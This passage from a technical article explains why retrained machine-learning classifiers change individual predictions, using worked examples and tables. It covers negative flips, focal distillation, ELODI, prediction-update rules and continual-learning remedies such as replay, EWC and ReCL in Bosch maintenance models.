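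This randomness can change a patient's estimated medical risk. In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume (2026) retrained each of several models 100 times and recorded the range of its risk estimates for the same person, leaving out the most extreme 5%. They did this once with new training samples and once with the same data but different random seeds, which determine the random choices in training. The table shows results for simulated patients whose true risk was between 40% and 50%. The neural network had two hidden layers.

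| Model | Training cases | Range with new samples (percentage points) | Range with new seeds only (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 500 | 26 | 0 |
| Neural network | 500 | 49 | 14 |
| Logistic regression | 5,000 | 8 | 0 |
| Neural network | 5,000 | 15 | 9 |

The models were almost equally accurate, at 73% to 74%, so their accuracy did not reveal the difference. The seed had no effect on logistic regression, a much simpler model, because its training involved no randomness. Miller and Blume describe the seed's effect on the neural networks as comparable to that of resampling the data. This fits the results with 5,000 cases better than those with 500, where resampling had over three times the effect of the seed.

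The seed still affected decisions when the networks had more training data. With a decision threshold near 53%, two neural networks that differed only in their seeds disagreed on 6.2% of these patients when trained on 500 cases and 6.9% when trained on 5,000. New training samples caused more disagreement, 39.8% with 500 cases and 15.5% with 5,000. Tossing a coin for each decision would give 50%.

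A wide range of estimates for a patient matters less when it lies entirely on one side of the threshold. Miller and Blume also used data from GUSTO-I, a trial of heart-attack treatments, to predict death within 30 days. The threshold was about 7%, and much of the neural network's instability affected patients whose estimated risk was well above it. A patient whose estimate moved between 20% and 40% would keep the same classification, although a doctor might reasonably trust the estimate less.

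### Finding fragile predictions with one extra model

Developers who can't run an ensemble in service can use a second model to find the answers most likely to change. Prastalo and Jablonka trained one extra network on a random resample of their chemistry data and ranked test molecules by its disagreement with the original. Reviewing the top 30% of molecules caught 48% to 83% of the changes seen across ten retrainings, depending on the dataset, compared with about 30% for a random selection of the same size. Ranking by all ten networks caught 58% to 100%, the most any ranking could achieve, because it used the same changes being counted.

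Ranking predictions by the original network's own uncertainty, measured by how evenly it spreads its probabilities, takes less compute but worked less well on every dataset. Reviewing the most uncertain tenth caught 21% to 47% of changes, compared with 25% to 60% when Prastalo and Jablonka ranked by disagreement.

The predictions most likely to change after retraining were often the ones chemists care about most. On three datasets with unequal classes, churn was two to four times as high for the rarer class. Retraining also changed the shortlists that a laboratory might use to choose its next experiments. On AMES, a set of chemicals tested for their ability to cause mutations, two retrained networks typically shared fewer than one molecule in their top tens. Although 89% of the molecules on these lists belonged to the target class, a laboratory would have run almost entirely different experiments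 depending on which list it followed.

Reviewing disagreements cannot catch a mistake that both networks make, and Prastalo and Jablonka warn that a model can be consistently wrong. Their results also suggest that an ensemble has to vary whatever is causing the instability. Averaging over seeds alone worked well on the images used by Wang and colleagues but not on most of these chemistry datasets, where resampling the data mattered more.

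### An update as a choice among good models

Several models usually fit a training set about equally well. Watson-Daniels and colleagues study the Rashomon set, which contains every model of a given type whose error is within a small tolerance of the best model's. These models can still disagree about a particular loan applicant. On this view, an update often replaces one good model with another, and some applicants get a different answer even though the evidence about them has not changed.

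Comparing good models before an update should help identify which answers are at risk, but less reliably when the update adds more data. Watson-Daniels and colleagues trained networks repeatedly on census, credit and mortgage data, and flagged every test case on which any two of the good ones disagreed. They then simulated a small update, which increased the training data from 95% of the dataset to all of it, and a large one, which doubled the data. The flagged cases included 73% to 85% of the answers that changed in the small update but only 47% to 68% in the large one.

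These percentages are approximate. For the mortgage data, the large update changed 4.2% of answers, and 68% of those would be 2.9% of all cases, but the reported share of flagged cases was only 2.1%.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues show that if the same random training procedure produced two models, neither has lower expected churn against a future version, so choosing one over the other doesn't help. Developers have to change the procedure or combine the models it produces. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, propose making the good models agree before combining them. They correct training labels that none of the models can predict, repair local biases and reconcile pairs of models that disagree around a given input. Developers can then distil the result into one model.

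In *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations*, Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick (2026) tested whether averaging a Rashomon set works as well as averaging models trained on random halves of the data. On a home-credit dataset, both ensembles of decision trees cut the average share of changed answers from 4.1% to 0.5%. On artificial data designed to favour the Rashomon set, averaging that set cut the share from 27.5% to 8.0%, while averaging the models trained on random halves cut it to 3.3%.

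Edelhertz and colleagues also found that an ensemble can make a stable classifier less stable. In a task that assigned causes of death from interviews with relatives, removing a single training record changed 0.2% of a decision tree's answers, but 1.3% of the answers from an ensemble of 500 trees, each trained on a random half of the training data. Choosing the halves at random adds variation, which shrinks only slowly as the ensemble grows. When they resampled the whole training set, 12.5% of the ensemble's answers changed, compared with 31.7% of the single tree's. Developers therefore need to test an ensemble on changes to the training data about as large as the updates they expect.

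Edelhertz and colleagues recommend handling near ties by combining an ensemble with the inflated argmax, a rule that can return more than one class. With two classes and a tolerance of 0.1, it returns both whenever their probabilities differ by less than about 0.07. The output therefore stays the same if one class's probability moves from 0.51 to 0.49. If that probability moves from 0.54 to 0.53, the output changes from one class to two, but the researchers' preferred measure counts this as stable because the output still includes the original class. The rule suits a doctor who can consider two possible causes of death, but not a car-safety system that must either sound an alarm or stay silent.

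## Amazon's image classifiers: avoiding new mistakes on old inputs

An ensemble gives more consistent answers, but the service has to run every network in it. In 2020, Yan and colleagues at Amazon Web Services looked for ways to preserve correct answers while deploying only one network. In their example of photo-management software, each new mistake on an old photo feels like a step backwards to the photo's owner, even if the software makes fewer mistakes overall. They called their goal positive-congruent training, which means lowering the error rate and the negative flip rate (NFR) together.

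They first compared published networks trained on ImageNet. Two copies of ResNet-152 differed only in their random starting weights. Each was right on 78.3% of the test images, but they disagreed on 10.4%. Two equally accurate networks must have as many positive flips as negative ones, so Yan and colleagues put the NFR at half the disagreement rate, or 5.2%. This assumes that whenever the two networks disagreed, one of them was right.

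Even a much better network misclassifies some images that the old one got right. AlexNet, from 2012, classifies about 56% of these images correctly. Replacing it with ResNet-152 raises accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, but about 3% of all images become negative flips, or roughly one in 19 of the images AlexNet got right.

### When a better model makes its users do worse

New mistakes on inputs a model used to get right do the most harm when people have learned when to trust it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, call an update compatible if it fits what users have learned from experience. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), they imagine a doctor whose software predicts hospital readmissions with 95% accuracy and is reliable for elderly patients. An update raises accuracy to 98% but makes new errors on elderly patients,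 and the doctor still trusts the software for those patients.

They tested this with a game. Workers recruited online decided whether boxes were defective, with advice from a program called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents. Workers could also ignore Marvin and have the right answer computed, which earned nothing. Accepting all of Marvin's advice would also earn nothing on average, so workers made money only by learning which kinds of boxes Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

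Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Workers did better if the update only removed errors. If it also introduced errors on kinds of boxes Marvin had previously gotten right, they did worse than workers whose Marvin had stayed at 80%, because they had to relearn when to trust it.

The payments help explain this. A worker who knew exactly where Marvin failed would earn 3.2 cents a box before the update and 3.4 cents after it. Accepting one wrong answer from Marvin costs 16 cents, as much as the update adds over 80 boxes. Bansal and colleagues chose a high penalty to imitate high-stakes decisions, so the result is weak evidence about uses where mistakes do little harm.

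Users may also not notice that they have something to relearn. In *What Lies Beneath*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) switched between two face-recognition models while people tried to identify historical photographs, and found that people had trouble noticing the change. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites evidence that users often keep trusting a system even when an update makes it worse.

### Focal distillation

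Bansal and colleagues proposed a training penalty for errors on examples that the old version got right, which gives those examples more weight. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tailors the penalty to each user, which improved the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility for some users far more than for others.

Yan and colleagues tested simple reweighting on two datasets. On ImageNet, it lowered the NFR only from 6.44% to 5.72%. On iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plant and animal species, the NFR rose from 7.77% to 11.07%. They found it hard to choose a weight that protects the old correct answers without making the network memorise the training images. Reweighting also gives the new version no information about the old one's response to each image beyond whether it was correct.

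Ordinary distillation does supply that information, but it pulls equally hard towards correct and incorrect answers. Focal distillation pulls harder where the old version was right. It minimises

training error + λ × Σ [α + β × 1(old version right)] × D

The sum runs over the training images, and 1(old version right) equals 1 if the old version classified the image correctly and 0 otherwise. D measures how far apart the two versions' outputs are, α is the weight on every image, β is the extra weight on images the old version got right, and λ sets the strength of the whole penalty.

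The more successful choice of D was half the squared distance between the two sets of logits. If the old version's logits are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 and the new version's are 1.5, 1.5 and 0.1, D is 0.25. With λ = 1, α = 1 and β = 5, the penalty is 1.5 if the old version was right and 0.25 if it was wrong. KL divergence worked about as well, but only after Yan and colleagues divided the logits by a large number such as 100 before applying softmax, which makes the divergence behave much like the squared distance.

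They tried several weights, training the same 18-layer network, ResNet-18, twice on ImageNet.

| α | β | New version's error rate (%) | NFR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (no distillation) | 30.29 | 6.44 |
| 0 | 1 (only where the old version was right) | 31.52 | 5.25 |
| 1 | 0 (ordinary distillation) | 31.12 | 3.90 |
| 1 | 1 | 30.59 | 2.75 |
| 1 | 5 | 30.47 | 2.35 |
| 1 | 10 | 30.44 | 2.39 |
| 1 | 20 | 33.55 | 6.94 |

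Distilling only the old version's correct answers worked worse than distilling all of its answers. Yan and colleagues explain that the new version has to learn the old one's behaviour from all the images, including those the old version got wrong, before it can avoid negative flips.

The table doesn't show how much of the improvement from 3.90% to 2.35% comes from the focus on correct answers, because a larger β also makes the distillation stronger overall. *ELODI* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence by comparing the methods when ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, replaces ResNet-18. Ordinary distillation gave an error rate of 28.4% and an NFR of 3.2%, while focal distillation gave 26.3% and 2.9%.

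### What fewer negative flips cost in accuracy

The main comparison also trained ResNet-18 twice on the same data. The ensembles had 16 networks each.

| Method | ImageNet error rate (%) | ImageNet NFR (%) | iNaturalist error rate (%) | iNaturalist NFR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 30.29 | 6.44 | 41.06 | 7.77 |
| Reweighting | 29.34 | 5.72 | 45.47 | 11.07 |
| Focal distillation, KL divergence | 30.63 | 2.50 | 41.81 | 2.83 |
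| Focal distillation, logits | 30.47 | 2.35 | 41.78 | 2.71 |
| Ensembles for both versions | 25.98 | 1.70 | 35.42 | 2.01 |

The iNaturalist networks all started from the same ImageNet-trained weights and still had a high NFR when no remedy was applied. Yan and colleagues also tried backward-compatible training, which keeps the internal representations of successive networks comparable. It left the ImageNet NFR almost unchanged, at 6.39%. *Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval* (2026) likewise treats compatible representations and preserved answers as separate goals.

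This comparison favors focal distillation because the new version had no advantage over the old one. A copy of the old version would have had the same accuracy and no negative flips. Imitating the old version could lose more accuracy when the new one has a better design or more data. Yan and colleagues also tested such updates on ImageNet, and the next table gives the results for focal distillation on logits.

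| Change in the new version | Old error rate (%) | New error rate, without / with (%) | NFR, without / with (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random start only | 30.24 | 30.29 / 30.47 | 6.44 / 2.35 |
| Larger network | 30.24 | 25.85 / 26.53 | 4.89 / 2.92 |
| Twice the images per class | 28.58 | 23.65 / 24.77 | 3.98 / 2.85 |
| Larger network and twice the images | 35.34 | 23.81 / 27.90 | 3.56 / 2.44 |
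| Twice as many classes | 19.30 | 23.65 / 25.11 | 8.05 / 7.37 |

The objection that focal distillation reduces accuracy is therefore right, and the loss is largest for the updates that developers want most. Focal distillation lowered accuracy by 0.2 points when the update brought no improvement and by 4.1 points when the new model was a larger network trained on twice as many images. In the second case, it gave up about a third of the accuracy gain to avoid roughly a third of the negative flips. Zhao and colleagues found an even larger loss in a similar test. An ordinary update cut the error rate from 34.3% to 24.7%, but an update with focal distillation cut it only to 33.1%.

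When the number of classes doubled, focal distillation did little to prevent new mistakes. An image that once had 500 possible labels now had 1,000, and some of the new classes resembled old ones. The old version had not been trained on the new classes, so distilling from it gave the new version no information about them.

Focal distillation needs the old model, but only during training, and developers who replace their own classifier usually have it. The method protects correct answers on ordinary inputs, but *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) notes that the method wasn't designed to stop an update from weakening a classifier's robustness, meaning its resistance to inputs that an attacker has altered.

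### Distilling an ensemble into one network

The ensembles of Yan and colleagues lowered both the error rate and the NFR, and neither version had to imitate the other. ELODI, or ensemble logit difference inhibition, tries to keep these benefits in a single network. For each version, Zhao and colleagues

1. train eight networks of the new version's design on the same data, from different random starts
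2. average their logits for each training image
3. train one more network on the correct labels and on the averaged logits of the ten highest-scoring classes
4. discard the eight networks and release the one that remains.

Ten classes are enough because the new version's wrong answer in a negative flip usually ranked high in the old version too. Matching all 1,000 classes gave slightly worse results.

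Networks that differ only in their random starting weights produce outputs that scatter around an average. ELODI trains each released version to stay near the average for its design, so two versions of the same design have nearly the same target. Because different designs have different averages, some negative flips remain no matter how many networks the developers train.

When ResNet-50 replaced ResNet-18, ELODI cut the NFR from 4.30% to 2.11% and the new version's error rate from 24.7% to 23.1%. Full ensembles of eight models had an NFR of 1.95% and an error rate of 22.4%. On AG News, a set of news articles in four categories, ELODI lowered the NFR between two text classifiers from 0.93% to 0.29%, with almost no change in accuracy.

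ELODI also avoids most of the accuracy loss that comes from imitating a weak predecessor. In the test where focal distillation had an error rate of 33.1% and an NFR of 2.7%, ELODI had an error rate of 23.1% and an NFR of 2.2%. Because no version copies a particular predecessor, the benefit continues over a series of updates. Across three successively larger networks, the NFR between any two was at most 2.25%, compared with 3.9% to 4.4% without a remedy.

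These results depend on training the old version with ELODI too, which raised that version's error rate from 30.2% to 31.0%. If the old version is an ordinary network already in service, Zhao and colleagues add a penalty for departing from its logits, so the first update still requires the old model. Developers also have to train eight extra networks for each release. Computing the ensemble's logits once in advance would take less work than running the ensemble throughout training, but it gave worse results.

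### Making room for new classes

Margin-preserving training, which Ricci and colleagues published in November 2025, deals with updates that add classes. The margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes. Adding classes adds logits that could be the highest, so margins shrink, and small changes can flip answers that used to have large enough margins to withstand them.

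During training, the method adds a fixed amount k to the logit of every new class. Suppose an image belongs to an old class with a logit of 4.0, and a new class has a logit of 3.0. With k = 1.5, the new class's logit becomes 4.5 during training, so the network has to widen the gap from 1.0 to more than 1.5 to classify the image correctly. After training, developers remove k, and the old class keeps its larger lead.

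The adjustment alone lowered the NFR on ImageNet from 9.2% to 7.7% but raised the overall error rate from 32.9% to 34.1%, because the network learned the new classes less well. Ricci and colleagues therefore combined it with focal distillation from the two teachers described earlier, which lowered the NFR to 6.1% and the error rate to 32.8%.

The overall error rate barely changed, but errors shifted from the old classes to the new ones. On the old classes, errors fell from 28.4% to 24.7%, slightly below the old version's 25.6%. Since half of the 1,000 classes were new, errors on the new ones must have risen from about 37.4% to 40.8%. This helps people who use the old classes but gives a weaker product to those who wanted the update for its new ones.

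In the same test, ELODI had a higher NFR (7.6%) but a lower error rate (32.1%). The comparison was somewhat unfavourable to ELODI because the old version was an ordinary network. When the update also replaced ResNet-18 with ResNet-50, margin-preserving training had an NFR of 3.8% and an error rate of 25.0%, compared with 4.3% and 24.4% for ELODI. Margin-preserving training needs one extra network, while ELODI needs eight, but developers have to tune k for each dataset. Ricci and colleagues set k to 4 for CIFAR-100 and 1.5 for ImageNet.

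### Updating a store of past answers

Some people who rely on a classifier can't retrain it. A photo service, for example, may hold billions of private images labeled by an earlier model, with no record of which labels are right. When a better model appears, the service has to decide which images to classify again and whether to accept each new label. *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (Träuble, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) calls this the prediction update problem.

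Their method keeps a probability for every possible label of every image, starting with all labels equally likely. Each time a model labels the image, the method multiplies each label's probability by the chance that the model would give that answer if the label were correct, then rescales the results to add up to 1. It estimates these chances from the model's answers on separate labelled images.

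Suppose there are ten classes, and the old model is right 80% of the time and the new one 90%, with errors spread evenly over the other classes. If the old model labels an image "truck" and the new one labels it "deer", the relative probability of "deer" is (0.2/9) × 0.9 and that of "truck" is 0.8 × (0.1/9), so "deer" is 2.25 times as likely.

Träuble and colleagues replace the stored label only if the new one is more likely by a factor greater than the harm of a negative flip divided by the benefit of a positive flip. If that ratio is 2, the service changes the label from "truck" to "deer", but if it is 5 or 10, the service keeps "truck" until it has more evidence. If the service can't run the new model on every image, it starts with those whose label probabilities are most evenly spread.

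They tested this on 25,000 ImageNet images, starting with AlexNet's labels and applying 16 successive models. The budget in the table is the share of images each new model could label.

| Budget | Rule for new labels | Final accuracy (%) | Negative flips over all updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Accept all | 79.2 | 24,214 |
| 100% | Majority vote of all models so far | 78.9 | 7,352 |
| 100% | Cost ratio of 10 | 77.0 | 2,112 |
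| 30% | Accept all | 78.5 | 9,708 |
| 30% | Cost ratio of 10 | 77.9 | 1,517 |
| 10% | Accept all | 76.1 | 2,468 |
| 10% | Cost ratio of 10 | 75.2 | 515 |

With the full budget, the cautious rule avoided more than 90% of negative flips, but accuracy was 2.2 points lower. Choosing uncertain images first also helped. When the service could run only 10% of images, picking them at random and accepting every new label gave just 71.3% accuracy.

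Oddly, the cautious rule did better with a 30% budget than with a full one. Träuble and colleagues attribute this to errors in the estimated probabilities. The method assumes that the models make mistakes independently, but models trained on the same photographs tend to make the same mistakes, so it can assign too high a probability to a wrong label.

Being cautious about accepting new labels sacrificed more accuracy on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in more varied conditions. Both the models and the estimates of their reliability were based on ImageNet. With a 10% budget, accepting every new label raised accuracy by 15.7 points and caused 996 negative flips. A cost ratio of 10 cut the flips to 122 but raised accuracy by only 9.2 points.

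## Bosch's maintenance models: learning new products without forgetting old ones

Most of the updates described so far train the new version on the old data again. Manufacturers often can't store their old data because of its volume, data-governance rules or the limits of their systems, according to *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies predictive maintenance at the engineering company Bosch, where models use sensor data to anticipate when machinery will need attention. Without the old data, manufacturers can train the existing model on new data alone, but this risks catastrophic forgetting.

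Leaving the model as it is doesn't work either. In one test, researchers divided data from Bosch machine tools into five datasets in time order and trained a classifier on the earliest. Its F1 score was 0.891 on that dataset but between 0.025 and 0.489 on the later ones. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a classifier finds most of the cases it should and raises few false alarms. The score fell because the data had changed, not because the classifier had forgotten anything, since its training had stopped. Sen, Goknil and colleagues (2023) built a pipeline for factories that learns from new sensor data while replaying selected parts of the old data.

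### Known products, unknown products and new faults

How hard an update is depends partly on what information comes with each input. Van de Ven and colleagues distinguish three settings. In the first, task-incremental learning, the model always receives the identity of the task, such as the product now on the line. Developers can then train a separate network for each product, which rules out forgetting. The challenge is to improve on separate networks by sharing what the products have in common or by using less memory and computation.

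In domain-incremental learning, the classes stay the same but the inputs change. A model might have to separate worn tools from sound ones on each new product, with no label showing which product a reading comes from. Class-incremental learning adds new classes, such as a type of fault that has not occurred before, and the model must choose among all the old and new ones. This is usually the hardest setting, because the model must separate classes that never appear together in its training data.

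A common test trains the network on handwritten digits, two digits at a time. In the task-incremental form, the network is given the pair and has to tell its digits apart, such as 0 from 1 or 2 from 3. In the domain-incremental form, it classifies any digit as odd or even. In the class-incremental form, it has to identify the digit.

*A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) points out that researchers can make a class-incremental test from any classification dataset by dividing up its classes. Real production is less orderly, and a line may return to a product it made months earlier. *InCLAD* (2026), a benchmark for visual inspection of factory parts, presents the same tasks in several orders. Its results show that performance depends on the structure of the task stream as well as the detector's design, so a method that works well on one sequence of products may do worse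 on another.

### How training on one product spoils the answer for another

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed in 1989 that training a neural network on a new task can quickly make it forget an old one. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had suggested that forgetting might be mild, because they expected the effects of many small weight changes on earlier tasks to mostly cancel out. McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on 17 addition problems involving the number one, such as 9 + 1, until it answered them properly, and then on 17 problems involving the number two. After a single pass through the second set, the network could no longer answer the first set properly. Even its answers to 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets, got much worse at first.

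McCloskey and Cohen also simulated a memory experiment in which people learned one list of word pairs and then a second, conflicting list. After the same amount of new learning, people retained about half of their answers from the first list, but the network retained almost none. Because of this difference, they called the interference catastrophic.

A model with only two weights is enough to show the mechanism:

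y = w1·x1 + w2·x2

Let x1 and x2 be readings from two sensors, and let y be a wear score, where 1 means worn and 0 means sound. A worn part of product A gives the readings (1, 1) and has a target of 1. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to the error and to that weight's input. The two inputs are equal, so the weights rise together from zero and stop at (0.5, 0.5).

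Next, a sound part of product B gives the reading (1, 0), with a target of 0, but the model's score is 0.5. Because x2 is zero, training can change only w1, which falls to 0. With the weights now at (0, 0.5), the score for the worn part of product A falls from 1 to 0.5. If the factory replaces only parts that score above 0.5, that worn part now stays in service, so the update has caused a negative flip.

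Weights of (0, 1) would give the right score for both products. The model therefore has enough capacity, but nothing in product B's data raises w2.

### The remedies on the same example

The table shows where training on product B ends under each remedy when it starts from (0.5, 0.5). Any penalty a method adds has the same weight as the error on the new data.

| Method | Final weights | Score for A (target 1) | Score for B (target 0) | What developers keep |
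|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 | Nothing |
| Replay | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | Old inputs and labels |
| Elastic weight consolidation | (0.25, 0.5) | 0.75 | 0.25 | Old weights and the importance of each |
| Penalty on w1 + w2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | Old weights and how they act together |
| Learning without forgetting | (0.25, 0.5) | 0.75 | 0.25 | The old model, during the update |
| Dark experience replay | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | Old inputs and the model's outputs |
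| Gradient projection | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | Directions in which the weights must not move |

**Replay** minimises

error on new examples + error on stored old examples

In the example, this is ½w1² + ½(w1 + w2 − 1)², which is zero only at (0, 1). Training approaches that point gradually. If it alternates between fitting product B completely and fitting product A completely, the weights go from (0, 0.5) to (0.25, 0.75) and then to (0, 0.75). Product A's error after each turn on product B is half what it was after the previous one, so its score drops at first and then recovers. A production line that keeps alternating between the two products would have the same effect without any stored data.

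Developers also have to decide which examples to store. *Continual Learning with Strong Experience Replay* (Zhuo, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) uses reservoir sampling, which gives every example seen so far the same chance of being stored. Once a store with M places is full, the nth example enters with probability M/n and replaces a stored example at random. With 1,000 places and a million readings, each reading has a 0.1% chance of being stored. A fault that occurred in 500 of those readings would have an average of 0.5 stored examples, and most likely none. Keeping a fixed number of examples per class protects rare faults, but the store then grows with the number of classes.

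Replay can work with fairly little data because learning something new usually takes more training than retaining it, according to van de Ven and colleagues. If the store is very small, though, the network may memorise its contents and still forget the rest of the old data.

**Elastic weight consolidation** (EWC) needs no old examples during the update. It minimises

error on new examples + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

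Here wᵢ* is the value of weight i after training on the old task, Fᵢ is that weight's estimated importance to the old task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The importance comes from the Fisher information, which indicates how much a small change in the weight would affect the old error. In the example, both weights have an importance of 1. Since w2 has no effect on product B's score, it stays at 0.5, while w1 stops partway between 0.5 and 0.

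A different λ would not solve the problem. Product A's score is too low by 0.5 − w1 and product B's is too high by w1, so the errors add up to 0.5 for any λ. A stronger penalty only moves error from the old product to the new one.

Product A's predictions stay correct as long as the two weights sum to 1, even if neither stays at 0.5. With the penalty (λ/2)(w1 + w2 − 1)² instead, w1 can fall without penalty if w2 rises by the same amount, and training reaches (0, 1) for any λ above zero. EWC would produce this penalty if it used the full Fisher information matrix, which also records how pairs of weights act together. Developers usually keep only the matrix's diagonal, which treats the weights as independent, because the full matrix for a network with a million weights has a trillion entries, while its diagonal has only a million. Some later methods use approximations that keep part of the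 information about pairs.

Van de Ven and colleagues report that penalties on individual weights have worked in task- and domain-incremental tests, but that models trained with them often fail to learn the boundaries between old and new classes. EWC alone would therefore be a poor choice for a maintenance model that must recognise new kinds of fault.

**Learning without forgetting** constrains the model's outputs instead of its weights. Before the update, developers run the old model on the new examples and record its outputs. They then minimise

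error on new examples + λ × distance from the old model's outputs on those examples

This is distillation without old data. In the example, the old model gives product B a score of 0.5, so the penalty pulls the new score towards 0.5 while the label pulls it towards 0. Training ends at the same weights as with EWC. The new data contain nothing like product A's reading, so the penalty can't preserve its score. If the new data had also included an unlabelled reading of (1, 1), the penalty would have kept that reading's score at 1.

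Learning without forgetting tends to work well when old and new inputs are similar, as when every task uses natural photographs. Two variants of the same machine part might be similar enough, but data from a new sensor or a different manufacturing process might not be. The example also puts the method at some disadvantage because both products share one output, so the old score conflicts directly with the new label. Separate outputs for each task avoid that conflict.

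**Dark experience replay** stores old inputs together with the logits that the model produced for them. The version known as DER++ also keeps the labels, and minimises

error on new examples + error on stored examples + α × squared distance from the stored logits

In the example, the old score for product A was already 1, so the result is the same as with ordinary replay. If the old model had scored the worn part at 0.9 instead, replaying the label would raise the score to 1, matching the stored output would keep it at 0.9, and weighting the two equally would give 0.95. Dark experience replay therefore trains the model directly for consistent predictions, while ordinary replay trains it for correct ones. If the old score had been a mistaken 0.2, matching the output alone would preserve the mistake, but DER++ with equal weights would raise the score to 0.6 and correct the decision.

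Zhuo and colleagues record the model's outputs when an example enters the store, which can happen halfway through training, so the stored outputs are not always those of the version that people used. Developers who want to preserve a released version's answers would do better to run that version on the stored examples before the update.

Zhuo and colleagues add to DER++ a penalty for departing from the old model's outputs on all the new data, much like the one in learning without forgetting. In class-incremental tests, this raised accuracy over DER++ by 9.2 percentage points on CIFAR-100 in 20 tasks and by 17.5 points on TinyImageNet, a smaller relative of ImageNet, in 10 tasks. In the two-weight example, the extra penalty would only do harm. It would leave product B's score at 0.25 without helping product A, because a single stored reading already contains everything the model must retain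 about product A. The penalty is more useful when the stored examples cover only a small part of what the network has learned.

**Gradient projection** restricts how the weights can move without changing the training objective. Product A's score depends only on w1 + w2, so the method removes any part of an update that would change this sum. The rest of the update lowers w1 and raises w2 by the same amount, moving the weights from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1). Once the method protects both products, the model has no free direction left and can't learn a third. Larger networks have far more directions, but each new product uses some of them up.

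### Why new training does so much damage

Hinton's suggestion that the changes would mostly cancel out is close to the truth for random changes to the weights. A trained network's weights can usually move in most directions with little effect on the old task. Only a few directions are steep, meaning a small step along them sharply increases the error on that task. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, measured how much of the update from training on a new task lies along these steep directions. Nearly 10% of it lay along the steepest 0.06% of directions, about 170 times as much as for a random update.

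They break forgetting down as follows:

rise in old error ≈ ½ × alignment × (size of update)² × average steepness

Alignment is 1 for a random update and higher for one weighted towards the steep directions. In the two-weight example, the update from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 0.5) has a squared size of 0.25, and both the alignment and the average steepness are 1. Even at this alignment, the old error, measured as half the squared difference from the target, rises by 0.125 because one of the model's two directions is steep. In the deep networks that Peng and colleagues tested, alignment made forgetting about a thousand times as large as it would have been with random updates.

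Adding a layer to the small model shows where the alignment comes from. Let y = v(u1·x1 + u2·x2), so that both readings pass through a shared weight v. Training on product A from small starting weights brings u1 and u2 to about 0.59 and v to about 0.84. The first step of training on product B then has an alignment of 2. That step lowers both u1 and v, and the lower v reduces the score for every reading, including product A's.

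Peng and colleagues find the same thing on a larger scale. Training on the old task concentrates a deep network's weights on a small number of directions. The new task's updates pass through those weights too, so they fall largely within the same directions, which include the steep ones. The alignment appeared even when the old task was classifying photographs and the new one was judging the sentiment of text, so similar data can't be the whole explanation. Their proof covers only simplified networks at the first step of new training, but they also measured the alignment in ordinary networks.

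This account also suggests that existing versions of gradient projection are incomplete, because they remove the alignment that arises as inputs pass forward through the network but not the part that arises as errors pass backward during training. Peng and colleagues added a second restriction for the backward pass, which reduced forgetting by 8.1% and improved final performance by 5.9% on average, compared with the existing versions. The analysis fits an older finding that models tend to forget less when their training method leads to flatter solutions, with fewer steep directions.

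### Rebuilding old examples from the model

Janetzky and colleagues take a different approach for the Bosch models. Their method, Reconstruction for Continual Learning (ReCL), recovers approximate training examples from the old model's weights and replays those. It relies on a theoretical result about certain classifiers trained by gradient descent. Their weights end up close to a weighted sum of gradients, one for each training example, where a gradient lists how the model's output would respond to a small change in each weight:

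weights ≈ λ₁ × gradient for example 1 + λ₂ × gradient for example 2 + …

ReCL starts with random inputs and adjusts them and the multipliers until the sum matches the actual weights. It then trains the model on the reconstructed examples and the new data together.

The two-weight model roughly shows how this can work. Its gradient for an example is the input. After training on product A, the weights are (0.5, 0.5), or 0.5 × (1, 1), so they point in the same direction as product A's reading. Replaying a reading in that direction, with the old model's score as its label, leads to weights of (0, 1). But reconstruction gets harder as examples accumulate. The new weights equal (1, 1) − (1, 0), a combination of the two real readings, but they also equal 1 × (0, 1), a reading that neither product gave.

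In the first version of the paper, Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and Feuerriegel (2024) added ReCL to six existing methods, including replay, EWC, learning without forgetting and gradient projection. ReCL improved all six on image datasets, in both class- and domain-incremental tests. The 2026 version adds SECOM, a public industrial dataset, and data from high-volume precision machining at Bosch. Janetzky and colleagues then applied the method to streaming data from Bosch machines. They report large gains throughout.

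The first version measured those gains with average accuracy and backward transfer, so a factory would still need to compare the old and new models' warnings part by part to find negative flips. That version also divided the reconstructed examples equally among the classes, which suits the standard image datasets, but in maintenance data failures are usually much rarer than normal operation.

ReCL saves storage but takes more computation. By default, it reconstructs as many examples as all the earlier tasks contained, so the work grows with each new product. The theory also excludes some common network components, such as bias terms, the constants a network adds to its internal sums.

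### Storage, privacy and the case for full retraining

ReCL also shows that deleting old data doesn't necessarily keep it private. Janetzky and colleagues point out that other researchers have recovered the entire training set of some two-class classifiers from the weights alone. If a company's rules forbid keeping certain records, it therefore has to ask whether the rules also forbid reconstructing them, and who may have a copy of the model.

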